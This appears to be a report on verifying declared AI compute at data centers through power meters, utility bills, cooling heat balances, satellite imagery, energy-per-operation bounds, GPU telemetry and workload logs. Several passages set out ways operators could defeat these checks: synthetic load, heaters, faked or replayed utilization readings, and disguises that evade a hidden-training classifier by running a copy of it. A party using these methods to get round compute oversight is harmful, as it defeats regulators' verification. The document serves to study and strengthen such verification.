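An operator with a decoy fleet wants its power use to look higher than it is, while one who computes in secret wants it to look lower. A record that reliably detects one kind of deception can therefore be poor at detecting the other.

| Record | Who controls it | What it covers | Main weakness against decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from chips and servers | Operator | Each chip, every second or faster | The operator's software passes them on |
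| Operator's rack and building meters | Operator | Racks, halls, cooling | The operator can alter the stored values |
| Utility bills and interval records | Utility | The whole site | Other loads behind the same meter |
| Grid connection records and permits | Utility or local authority | The most the site could draw | Capacity says nothing about use |
| Trusted meters | Verifier | Wherever the verifier installs them | Heaters and other loads beyond the meter |

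Chip sensors give the most detailed readings. Vercellino and colleagues cite Nvidia's documentation for an accuracy of about ±5%, which is good enough for many purposes if the operator is honest. Rack meters measure the whole server more accurately, but their readings usually travel over the operator's network into the operator's management software, as they did at Brookhaven. A verifier who receives a spreadsheet from that software has to trust that the operator didn't alter the readings at any step.

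Utility bills are stronger evidence against a decoy than against hidden computing, because to inflate the bill the operator has to buy the electricity or persuade the utility to join the fraud. But the operator can use that electricity for something else behind the same meter, such as a workshop or a cryptocurrency mine. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider utility records as a way to find undeclared data centers and note that crypto mines, cold stores and continuous industrial processes have the same flat, round-the-clock demand as data centers. With a decoy fleet, the verifier already has the address, but a mine in the next hall could still make the bill match the declared chips. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign inspector may not get.

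Connection records and permits show whether a building could run the servers at all, a question that arose over the allegedly false leases in the Super Micro case. With a 5 MW connection and no generation of its own, the example site could run about 480 of its 1,000 servers at full load. Epoch AI also reads air-quality permits, which list the number and size of backup generators. Operators often size the generators for the site's peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites.

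A trusted meter, which the verifier owns and the operator cannot alter, removes most of these doubts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose clamping one onto the input cable of a rack or a whole facility, which needs no change to the chips. Their study tests for hidden training and uses simulated power data, so it doesn't show that such a meter catches decoys. Their method needs at least two readings a second to find patterns in the power trace, but hourly averages would be enough to count servers. The meter's position matters more, because a meter at the site boundary also measures power used by the workshop and the mine. Meters on the cables that feed the server racks exclude that power and remove the uncertainty about PUE. The verifier also has to meter every cable, since data centers commonly give each rack two separate supplies.

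Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates facility power as a coarse proxy for computing that is usable today but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A more accurate meter would not remove this limit, because it would still measure only electricity.

Utility bills understate a site's power use when the site generates some of its own electricity. Many AI developers install gas turbines so that they can start operating before the grid connection is ready. On-site generation leaves a serious gap in checks for hidden computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, and concludes that a state might be able to generate that much covertly.

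The operator of a decoy fleet would use a generator mainly to explain away a low power bill. Suppose the example site's bill shows 6.5 MW, and its operator claims that every server is busy and that the site's own turbines supply the missing 3.9 MW. At 35% efficiency, those turbines would burn around 270 MWh of gas a day. The verifier can check this against the gas supplier's meter and can also put a meter on the generator's output.

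### Heat and water

Since a server's electricity ends up as heat, the cooling system offers a second measurement of the same quantity. For liquid cooling,

heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Water absorbs about 4.19 kJ per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. If the example site's cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the servers, removing 8 MW of heat takes 8,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or about 191 kilograms (191 litres) of water a second. At 5 MW, the site needs only 119 litres a second, or it can keep the pumps at full speed and let the water warm by 6.3°C. A verifier can estimate the heat removed using its own flow meter and two thermometers.

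The measurement is less precise when the temperature rise is small. If each thermometer is off by 0.1°C, the error in the difference between the two readings is typically about 0.14°C, which is 1.4% of a 10°C rise. If the fleet is idle and the pumps stay at full speed, the rise is only 2.5°C and the same error is nearly 6%.

The verifier must also compare each heat measurement with the right power figure. The water loop through the servers should carry heat equal to the computing power, 8 MW in the example. The equipment outside the building has to shed nearly the full 10.4 MW, because the electricity that runs the chillers and pumps also turns into heat. In air-cooled halls some heat bypasses the water, so the verifier needs to measure the airflow or allow for it.

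If the meters show 8 MW going to the servers but the cooling water carries away only 5 MW, someone has inflated the power records or is sending electricity elsewhere through a cable. If the water carries away more heat than the metered power can account for, the site has an undeclared power supply, which would suggest hidden computing. If heat and power match, the power reading is probably accurate. They would also match if the operator had replaced its servers with electric heaters, but it would still have to pay for all that power.

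Water bills allow a weaker version of the same check. Many sites shed heat by evaporating water, which takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. If the example site removed all its servers' heat this way, it would evaporate about 290,000 litres a day at full load and 180,000 at 5 MW. In practice, water use per kilowatt-hour depends heavily on the cooling design and the climate, and a site with dry coolers evaporates nothing.

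*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 analysis funded by Amazon Web Services and posted on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, reports that seven of the twenty largest operators do not publish their water use per kilowatt-hour of computing. Among the rest, some report the water they withdraw and others only the water they lose, mostly to evaporation. Because the public data are so uneven, a verifier would do better to compare a site's water use with its own earlier months. A sudden fall with no change in weather or equipment suggests that some of the load has gone.

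### What satellites can resolve

Most published work on remote sensing is about finding data centers or estimating their size. This helps detect hidden computing, but a decoy fleet is at a declared address, and the verifier wants to know what is running inside.

Ordinary optical satellite images show the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that an analyst can identify the main features of a large site, such as substations and cooling towers, at a resolution of 50 cm, but generally needs better than 30 cm to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. The number of chips, their type and the power they draw are much harder to determine from the images.

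Epoch AI estimates computing power from the number and size of the cooling fans. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW under the industry's standard assumption that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C). The method rarely works this well. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first got an unrealistic 1.5 GW because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

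For the 8,000-chip site, an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could fall anywhere between 5.7 and 11.2 MW. A more precise estimate would not expose the decoy, because the chillers stay on the roof after the servers are gone. But an optical image can show that a building was never equipped to run the declared fleet.

Smaller data centers are also harder to identify from images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building, while a 1 MW site's chillers resemble those of a hospital or hotel.

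Thermal images come closer to showing what is in use. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to the news report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company said the image shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. Such an image could distinguish a working hall from one that is switched off, but it does not measure power use in megawatts.

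It is difficult to convert infrared brightness into an accurate temperature. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which deals with hidden sites, explains the problem for the sea surface. SatVu's newer HotSat-2 satellite also resolves 3.5 metres, but it records mid-wave infrared. The instruments that measure absolute sea temperature compare two longer wavelengths to correct for water vapour, and their resolution is much coarser. On rooftop equipment, different metals and paints also radiate differently at the same temperature. A satellite records a single moment, and an operator who knows when it passes can plan for it.

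*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and aerial images, including infrared, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A sensible way to detect decoys would be to compare images of the same building over many months and send an inspector when a hall that should be busy goes cold. A warm hall would still need other checks, because the heat may not come from AI chips. The Rockdale site, for example, gives off a great deal of heat from machines that mine bitcoin.

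## How much computing a metered amount of energy implies

A meter measures energy, but operators usually declare work, such as training a particular model. One natural measure of that work is the number of operations, the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform. Converting energy into operations requires knowing how much energy each operation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much this varies and calculated how much computing an operator could hide in the uncertainty. Their paper is about the amount of work that ran, whereas the earlier simulation study by Kimpson and colleagues is about the kind of work. Both papers test for hidden computing, but the measurements are also relevant to decoys.

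### Why the energy per operation varies

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is power that a chip draws but doesn't use for computing, such as leakage and idle power. Suppose a chip draws 300 W, of which 100 W is overhead. If each operation takes 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), the other 200 W is enough for 100 trillion operations a second. At 1 pJ each, it is enough for 200 trillion. The meter reads 300 W either way, so the verifier needs to know the energy per operation to work out how much computing the chip did, and the operator has a lot of control over that figure.

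A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch takes a little energy. The energy an operation uses depends on how much circuitry switches and on the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed has no direct effect on this figure, because a chip with a faster clock performs more operations per second but uses the same energy for each.

Number format has the largest effect on how much computing a given amount of energy implies. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers uses far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit ones, and on the Nvidia A100 chips that Kimpson and colleagues tested, format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a small test program on a newer chip drew 16.75 W with 4-bit numbers and about 46 W with 8-bit ones. An operator can also change how much energy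 the same job uses. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes using 16-bit operations to carry out 32-bit matrix multiplications on a GB200 chip. For large matrices, this was about 40% more power-efficient than the chip's native 32-bit method, which took more than twice as long.

The numbers being processed also affect energy use, because a circuit uses more energy when its bits flip between operations. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes this as the reason random inputs draw more power than repetitive ones. The effect was a factor of 1.88 in the tests by Kimpson and colleagues. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on AI training software, cites an A100 experiment in which random matrices drew 67% more power than matrices of fixed values.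 Data can also change the speed. In the report's own test on a newer B300 chip, filling one matrix with zeros cut the time for a type of multiplication by 39%. The test did not record power, so the cause is uncertain.

Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than multiplying them. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures for Nvidia's H100 of 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 187 pJ, roughly the energy of 360 operations. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it, so the fetch adds little energy per operation. In the A100 tests, the location of the data changed the energy per operation by only 4%. The change would be larger for jobs that reuse their data less.

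Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage because the cluster they used did not let them fix the clock speed. They assume a factor of about 1.5, which corresponds to moving the voltage 10% either way. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff varied the clock speed on four Nvidia GPU models in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026). Power rose linearly with clock speed up to a transition point, then faster. In a stress test on the H200, choosing the best clock speed gave about 100 billion operations a second per watt, compared with 80 billion when they limited power instead. These figures include idle power, so they do not isolate the effect of voltage, but they confirm that an operator can change how much energy a job uses by changing the clock settings.

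### How much hidden work fits under a power reading

Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who really runs a declared job and secretly runs something else on the same chip. Over any period, the energy has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations. An honest operator might have had expensive data and high overhead, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds

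declared operations × highest honest cost + highest overhead

A cheating operator runs the declared job as cheaply as possible, keeps overhead low, and spends the saved energy on hidden operations that are also as cheap as possible. That gives the energy cap:

hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest − lowest declared cost) + range of overhead energy] ÷ lowest hidden cost

The cap rises with the amount of declared work because every declared operation adds uncertainty about how much energy the job should have used.

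The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. If the declared job takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, only 1 − *h* of the time is left. Hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work, though. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in fp16, the 16-bit format common in AI training, and 624 trillion in int8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. The ratio between the two peaks, *γ*, is 2 in this case, and the capacity cap is

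hidden operations ≤ (1 − *h*) × *γ* × the chip's full capacity in the declared format

Hidden work cannot exceed either the energy cap or the capacity cap, so the bound is the smaller of the two. Kimpson and colleagues express it in "machines", where one machine is all the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format over the period. As declared work increases, the energy cap rises and the capacity cap falls, so the worst case for the verifier is where they cross.

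### What the A100 measurements gave

Kimpson and colleagues first ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory placement. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ, for int8 when every number was zero, to 19.5 pJ, for 32-bit numbers in a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. Within fp16, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. These averages include the chip's idle power.

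Idle power varied from 62.9 W on a cold chip with no program loaded to 96.2 W just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction, Kimpson and colleagues use an overhead range of 59.8 to 101.0 W, which is 41.2 W wide.

The energy used by hidden work was measured by running a fixed fp16 job at the start of a ten-second window and adding more and more operations on zeros. Each extra int8 operation used 0.53 pJ and each extra fp16 operation 0.77 pJ. These figures are below the average energy per operation because the chip would have drawn its idle power anyway. The bound uses slightly lower values, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, to allow for statistical error.

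With these numbers, and with the declared work confirmed as fp16, the two caps in machines are

energy cap = 2.14*h* + 0.26

capacity cap = 2 × (1 − *h*)

They cross at *h* = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. There, the declared job averages 131 trillion operations a second. Uncertainty about its power use can hide 143 W, and uncertainty about overhead can hide another 41 W. Together, these 184 W can power about 361 trillion int8 operations a second, or 1.16 machines' worth. The hidden work can exceed one machine's worth because it uses int8, the faster format.

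The true worst case is probably lower. The calculation assumes that the most energy-efficient declared work, the lowest overhead and the most energy-efficient hidden work can all occur together, which Kimpson and colleagues do not show. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds their own programs reached, 246.9 trillion operations a second in fp16 and 307.7 trillion in int8, the bound falls to 0.91.

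One experiment tested how much work an operator could hide by comparing pairs of runs that used nearly the same energy. The honest run did a declared fp16 job on data that takes more energy to process. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, and added hidden int8 work. In one pair, the runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules. The verifier's test accepted a cheating run if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average, and the largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 machines. The worst case for an A100 with a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

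Even 0.41 may overstate the practical danger. The hidden operations use about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which is useless work. In a separate experiment, Kimpson and colleagues measured at least 2.5 pJ per operation for int8 work with real data. At 2.5 pJ per operation, the same energy would support only about 0.09 machines of hidden work.

### Narrowing the bound

A verifier who knows more than the meter reading and the number format can reduce the bound a lot. In this table, each row keeps the knowledge and assumptions of the rows above it:

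| What the verifier adds | Worst case, in machines | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed fp16 format for the declared work | 1.16 | The declared work really ran |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | The verifier can observe the chip's clock and memory use, and the verifier's own chips match to within about 0.05 pJ per operation |
| A higher minimum cost for hidden work | 0.071 | Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the AI workloads tested |
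| A narrower overhead range | 0.059 | The chip stays loaded and warm throughout |

Re-running the declared work has the most demanding condition, because the verifier must know the clock speed. Without it, the verifier does not know the voltage either, and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a chip could attest to its own clock speed, that the site could lock its clocks, or that an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions, but none of these methods is ready to use. It is also partly an assumption that different chips use the same energy per operation. The figures agreed to within 2–3% on three more A100s, but nobody has measured the gap between different chip models. If that gap were 0.2 pJ per operation, the bound would be about 0.54.

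The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the operator wants to compute. Kimpson and colleagues took one trained layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, converted it to int8 and ran it on real text. The two versions they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, at least about five times as much as operations on zeros. It is reasonable to ignore hidden work on zeros, but some other useful computation might use less energy per operation than these two examples.

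An operator training a frontier model in secret would probably use fp16 or a similar format instead of int8. If the verifier assumes this, the bound with a confirmed declared format falls from 1.16 to 0.66, and re-running the declared work lowers it to 0.23.

About 70% of the final bound of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trustworthy direct reading of overhead would roughly halve the bound, to 0.030. Better knowledge of a chip's idle state would therefore help more at this stage than further work on how much energy operations use.

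All these values come from one GPU model, the A100, which is several generations old. Kimpson and colleagues also read energy from the chip's own counter, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. A verifier's external meter would also record power lost in conversion and used for cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise the bound.

No version of the bound covers a whole facility, which is a serious gap. If each chip has its own meter, an operator has little room to hide computing. A chip fully busy with declared work has no free time, even though the formula leaves it plenty of spare energy, and a chip declared idle can hide only about 0.26 machines' worth of operations within its overhead range. But if the two chips share a meter, the operator could run the declared job with less energy on the busy chip and use the saved energy for hidden work on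 the idle one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, suggests that combining electricity grid records with meters inside declared sites could place tight limits on hidden computing there, but leaves this for future work.

### What the same numbers mean for decoys

The bound assumes that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues state this assumption and add that a power meter alone cannot confirm it. With a decoy fleet, this assumption is what is in doubt. Their paper does not consider decoys, so what its numbers imply for them is this report's inference.

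A registered A100 that draws 380 W, close to its 400 W rating, can perform 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second at 19.5 pJ each, which is its published peak for that format. If it is doing int8 operations at 0.786 pJ each, the same power is enough for 483 trillion a second, about 25 times as many. That rate is below the published int8 peak but above the 307.7 trillion a second that the programs in the study reached. At that measured rate, 380 W works out to 1.24 pJ per operation, which is plausible for int8 work on less repetitive data, and the int8 rate is still about 16 times the 32-bit rate.

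A count of operations is only a rough measure of useful work, because an operation's worth depends on its number format. Confirming the format narrows the range considerably, to a factor of about two within fp16. But a verifier can confirm a job's format only if the job ran. If the verifier has only the meter, the load might be something other than a chip, such as an electric heater that draws 380 W and performs no operations.

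Energy does limit how much work a chip can have done:

operations ≤ (total energy − lowest overhead) ÷ lowest energy per operation

Suppose an A100 averages 150 W over a month while its operator declares fp16 training at 60% of the chip's capacity. Subtracting the lowest overhead, 59.8 W, leaves about 90 W. The lowest fp16 energy use in the study was 0.76 pJ per operation, so 90 W is enough for at most 119 trillion operations a second, or 38% of the chip's capacity. The declaration must be false, whatever data the operator used, unless the chip ran at a more efficient voltage than the study covered.

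This ceiling is useful against idle chips, stripped boards and dummies. It also works for a whole facility, since the energy and operations of individual chips add up. By the same calculation, though, an A100 that averages about 300 W could have been working at its full published fp16 speed, so above that level the ceiling no longer rules out any amount of computing the chip could do. The verifier also needs the lowest energy per operation for the particular chip model. Applying the A100's 0.76 pJ to a chip that uses 0.52 pJ per operation would put the ceiling about a third too low and could lead to a false accusation.

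Metered energy can set a ceiling on the work done but not a floor. Calculating a floor would require dividing the energy by the highest possible energy use per operation. Kimpson and colleagues do not need that figure for hidden computing, because inefficient operations only reduce how much a cheater can compute with the same energy. The operator of a decoy fleet, however, wants to use a lot of energy on little work, and there is no limit to how much energy it can use per operation. To calculate a floor, the verifier would have to know that the energy went into operations of a known kind, which is most of what the declaration was supposed to establish.

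Real AI chips can also draw most of their normal power without producing anything useful. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips. When thousands of chips train one model together, they pause at the same moments to exchange data, causing power swings that can endanger the grid. To prevent this, Meta's engineers fill the dips with dummy calculations, which can draw nearly 800 W per chip, compared with a normal limit of 1,020 W. A verifier with only an energy reading could not distinguish these calculations from training.

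Declaring more work also leaves less room for hidden computing but increases the amount of work that could be missing. If an operator truthfully declares that a chip is fully busy, it has no time left for hidden work, so the bound on hidden computing is zero. If the declaration is false, all of the declared work may be missing. The verifier can learn how much energy the declared job should have used by re-running it, which narrows the bound on hidden computing from 1.16 to 0.059. This doesn't help detect missing work, because an operator can match that energy total with useless work or a heater.

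A lower limit on the amount of computing has to come from evidence about the work itself. Kimpson and colleagues list several possible sources, including cryptographic proofs and "proof-of-useful-work" schemes, and note that the latter provide only a lower limit on the declared work. A check for decoys needs this kind of limit, although it is not enough to catch hidden computing.

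## Utilization counters and workload logs

Operators already collect readings from their chips, such as power, temperature and utilization, and their scheduling software logs which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Both records are much more detailed than an electricity bill, but the verifier gets them through the operator, and the operator of a decoy fleet wants them to show a busy site.

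### What "GPU utilization" measures

In most monitoring tools, GPU utilization is a share of time. Nvidia's documentation page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a short sampling period, at most a second, in which the chip was running at least one kernel (a program written for the GPU). Memory utilization is the percentage of that period in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory. Neither figure depends on how much work the chip did. A kernel that runs constantly gives a GPU utilization near 100% whether it uses a tiny part of the chip or all of it.

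Two other quantities, arithmetic throughput and memory traffic, are closer to what a verifier wants to know. Arithmetic throughput is the number of operations a chip performs per second. The verifier can divide it by the chip's peak throughput to get utilization as a share of arithmetic capacity. Memory traffic is the number of bytes moved in and out of memory per second.

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its memory can deliver about 2 trillion bytes a second. If it runs a language model with 7 billion two-byte parameters, it has to read all 14 GB of them to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which takes 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token is about 14 billion operations, which take less than a twentieth of a millisecond, so with one user the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. It produces about 143 tokens a second and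 uses 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity. With 64 users, it can produce 64 tokens from each pass through the parameters.

| What the A100 runs | GPU utilization (share of time) | Memory traffic | Share of arithmetic capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial kernel that never stops | Near 100% | Almost none | Almost 0% |
| The language model, one user | Near 100% | Near the maximum | 0.6% |
| The language model, 64 users | Near 100% | Near the maximum | 41% |

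These figures leave out the memory that each user's conversation needs, so real speeds would be lower. Still, the chip in the second row is doing real work for a customer at low arithmetic throughput, so low throughput isn't good evidence of a decoy. A high GPU utilization reading proves little, but a low reading over a month means that no kernel ran for most of that time, so the chip can't have done a month's work.

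### How the readings check one another

A chip's readings are physically linked, so a verifier can check them against each other. Heavy arithmetic draws power and soon warms the chip. A model has to fit in memory, and chips that train one model together have to exchange data.

| What the operator declares | What the readings should show | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy training on every chip | Power far above idle, with temperature following | 100% GPU utilization at close to idle power |
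| One model spread over many chips | Regular bursts of traffic between the chips | Busy chips that exchange almost nothing |
| A server that runs a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format | At least 140 GB of memory in use across its chips | Nearly empty memory |
| Chips at full speed in a cool hall | High clock speeds and high power together | High clock speeds and low power for weeks |

Each mismatch can have an innocent cause. A chip waiting for slow storage may keep a kernel running while drawing little power, and a badly written program can cause the same pattern for months. The comparisons work best on specific declarations, because almost any readings fit a declaration of "customer workloads".

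Checking reported utilization against power, temperature and memory readings would expose an operator who leaves chips idle and edits only the utilization figure. It would not detect synthetic load, which also draws power, heats the chips and fills their memory.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects and signs

Such readings are most likely to leave the data center through Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that Nvidia will require its neocloud customers outside the United States to use. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's post announcing general availability, the agent collects readings from the server, its GPUs, the network and the links between GPUs, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The readings include power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth and hardware errors. According to Nvidia's *Configuration*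 page, the agent by default sends metrics every minute and updates its hardware inventory every hour. The service keeps the data for a year unless the customer changes the setting.

A year of minute-by-minute readings from every chip would be very useful for finding an idle fleet, but Fleet Intelligence's cryptographic check covers only each GPU's firmware and configuration. Once a day, or on request, the agent obtains measurements of these, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unmodified firmware produced the measurements, which a dummy could not do. However, a chip that has been idle since the last check could still pass.

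The signed check also works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, the agent reports readings without the check. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, the check does not cover systems in confidential-computing mode, in which the hardware shields a customer's data from the operator.

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for operators who want to monitor their own machines. They can choose which components report, change the intervals, and switch off the metrics or the signed check entirely. One sample configuration in Nvidia's documentation turns off the component for detailed profiling. A requirement to run Fleet Intelligence therefore needs to specify the settings too, or an operator can comply while sending very little data.

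When Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it said the service was opt-in and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service has since become less optional. Even before the late-November requirement for neoclouds, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia says the purpose of the new requirement is to let customers verify the "identity and location" of their products for Commerce Department audits. This stated purpose does not include checking utilization.

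An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet-based services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The place names on the tool's dashboard, however, come from the customer. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the customer assigns each machine to a "compute zone", which might be a data center, a state or a country, so a machine's zone doesn't confirm where it is.

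### Recognizing training from nine counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much ordinary readings reveal about a GPU's work. They wanted to catch someone who trains a model while pretending to do something else.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second: the share of time the GPU is busy, the share of time its memory is busy, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Reading these counters does not measurably slow the job. They cite an earlier scheme based on a detailed profiler that makes programs 13 to 54 times slower, which no cloud company would accept in normal operation. The nine counters do not expose a model's parameters or its training data.

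The data came from 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference, which means using a trained model. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. A classifier made of 400 decision trees labelled 30-second stretches of readings as training or not, and was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and mislabelled about 3% of everything else as training.

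Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier, retraining it after each one. Their disguises included throttling the chip, mixing training with inference, imitating the readings of a cryptocurrency miner, and spreading the job over several GPUs. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the family left out. Average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. The disguises that used several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

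In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier. One disguise ran a copy of it alongside the job and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag the job. Disguises from this round escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier detected 43–87% of those left out of its training. This is a harsh test, since the evader would need to have obtained the verifier's software. None of the experiments used more than eight GPUs, so applying the results to a cluster of thousands is an extrapolation.

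The classifier should have no trouble detecting an idle fleet that the operator declares to be training, because the data included idle chips. For synthetic load, the relevant error is the 3% of other work that the classifier mistook for training. No one in the experiments tried to make useless work look like training, so the rate would presumably be much higher against an operator determined to do so.

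The physical argument for detection is also weaker against decoys. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much as the initial pass. Someone who trains in secret has to hide the extra energy this uses or train more slowly, but an operator of sham work doesn't need to hide its energy use. It could even train a real model on worthless data, which the classifier would correctly label as training.

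### Readings that pass through the operator's software

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs but does not control the software that manages the machine, so the cloud company can trust its own readings. The other is an operator who owns the hardware. For this case, they have to assume that the operator cannot alter the counters or feed false readings to the verifier. In a decoy case the suspect is the operator, so the results depend heavily on this assumption.

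Utilization readings from today's chips can be faked. A reading passes through the chip's firmware, a driver on the server and a monitoring program before it leaves the site, and an operator with full control of the server can report values that no sensor produced. The operator can also record readings from a busy week and replay them in a quiet one, which is harder to notice because the values are realistic and consistent with one another.

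Nvidia has published the agent's source code, which lets customers see what the agent collects but does not assure Nvidia that they are running an unmodified copy. The signature Nvidia describes covers the chip's firmware and configuration, but Nvidia's documentation describes no equivalent for the utilization metrics.

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that would make the readings trustworthy:

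- a protected path from the counter to the monitoring software, so that the operator cannot change a value on the way;
- a signature from a key in the hardware, bound to a fresh random number from the verifier so that old readings are useless;
- a check at startup that the monitoring software is the approved version.

The second item is the method that location checks already use, and Blackwell chips already sign their firmware measurements, so signing utilization readings looks like a fairly small technical step. The signed readings could still be attacked. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have broken protected-execution systems cheaply, and that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its confidential-computing mode defends against. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that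 rents GPUs from a cloud company, but it is more worrying when the suspect owns the building and has years alone with the hardware.

Without signatures, a verifier can compare the reported power with a trusted meter. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on a small scale, using an ordinary smart plug to check the power a GPU reported during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In a data center, a server's meter should show somewhat more power than the sum of its chips' readings. A replayed week of readings would probably fail this comparison unless the operator also reproduced that week's electricity use.

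### What a workload log adds

A workload log lists jobs, with the chips each one used, its start and end times, and sometimes its output, such as the number of tokens served. The verifier can add up the chip-hours and check whether the fleet could have provided them. At the example site, 8,000 chips provide 5.76 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a log that totals more than that is false. A log that shows one chip running two full-time jobs at once is also false.

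Comparing the log with the meter is more demanding. Suppose the log lists 4 million chip-hours, or 69% of the month's capacity. If the jobs loaded the servers fully, the site should have drawn an average of about 8 MW. If the meter averaged only 6.5 MW, that is enough for 2.88 million fully loaded chip-hours, so more than a million of the logged chip-hours seem to be missing.

Lighter jobs might explain the low meter reading. The 4 million chip-hours would fit it if busy servers drew an average of 6.3 kW instead of 8 kW, and Latif and colleagues measured almost exactly 6.3 kW for one of their image-classifier runs. The verifier therefore has to check which jobs the log contains. If they were mostly language-model training, at 7.92 kW a server, the meter reading is still about 18% too low. That shortfall is convincing if the verifier has measured the PUE and some sample servers, but not if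 it is working from rough estimates.

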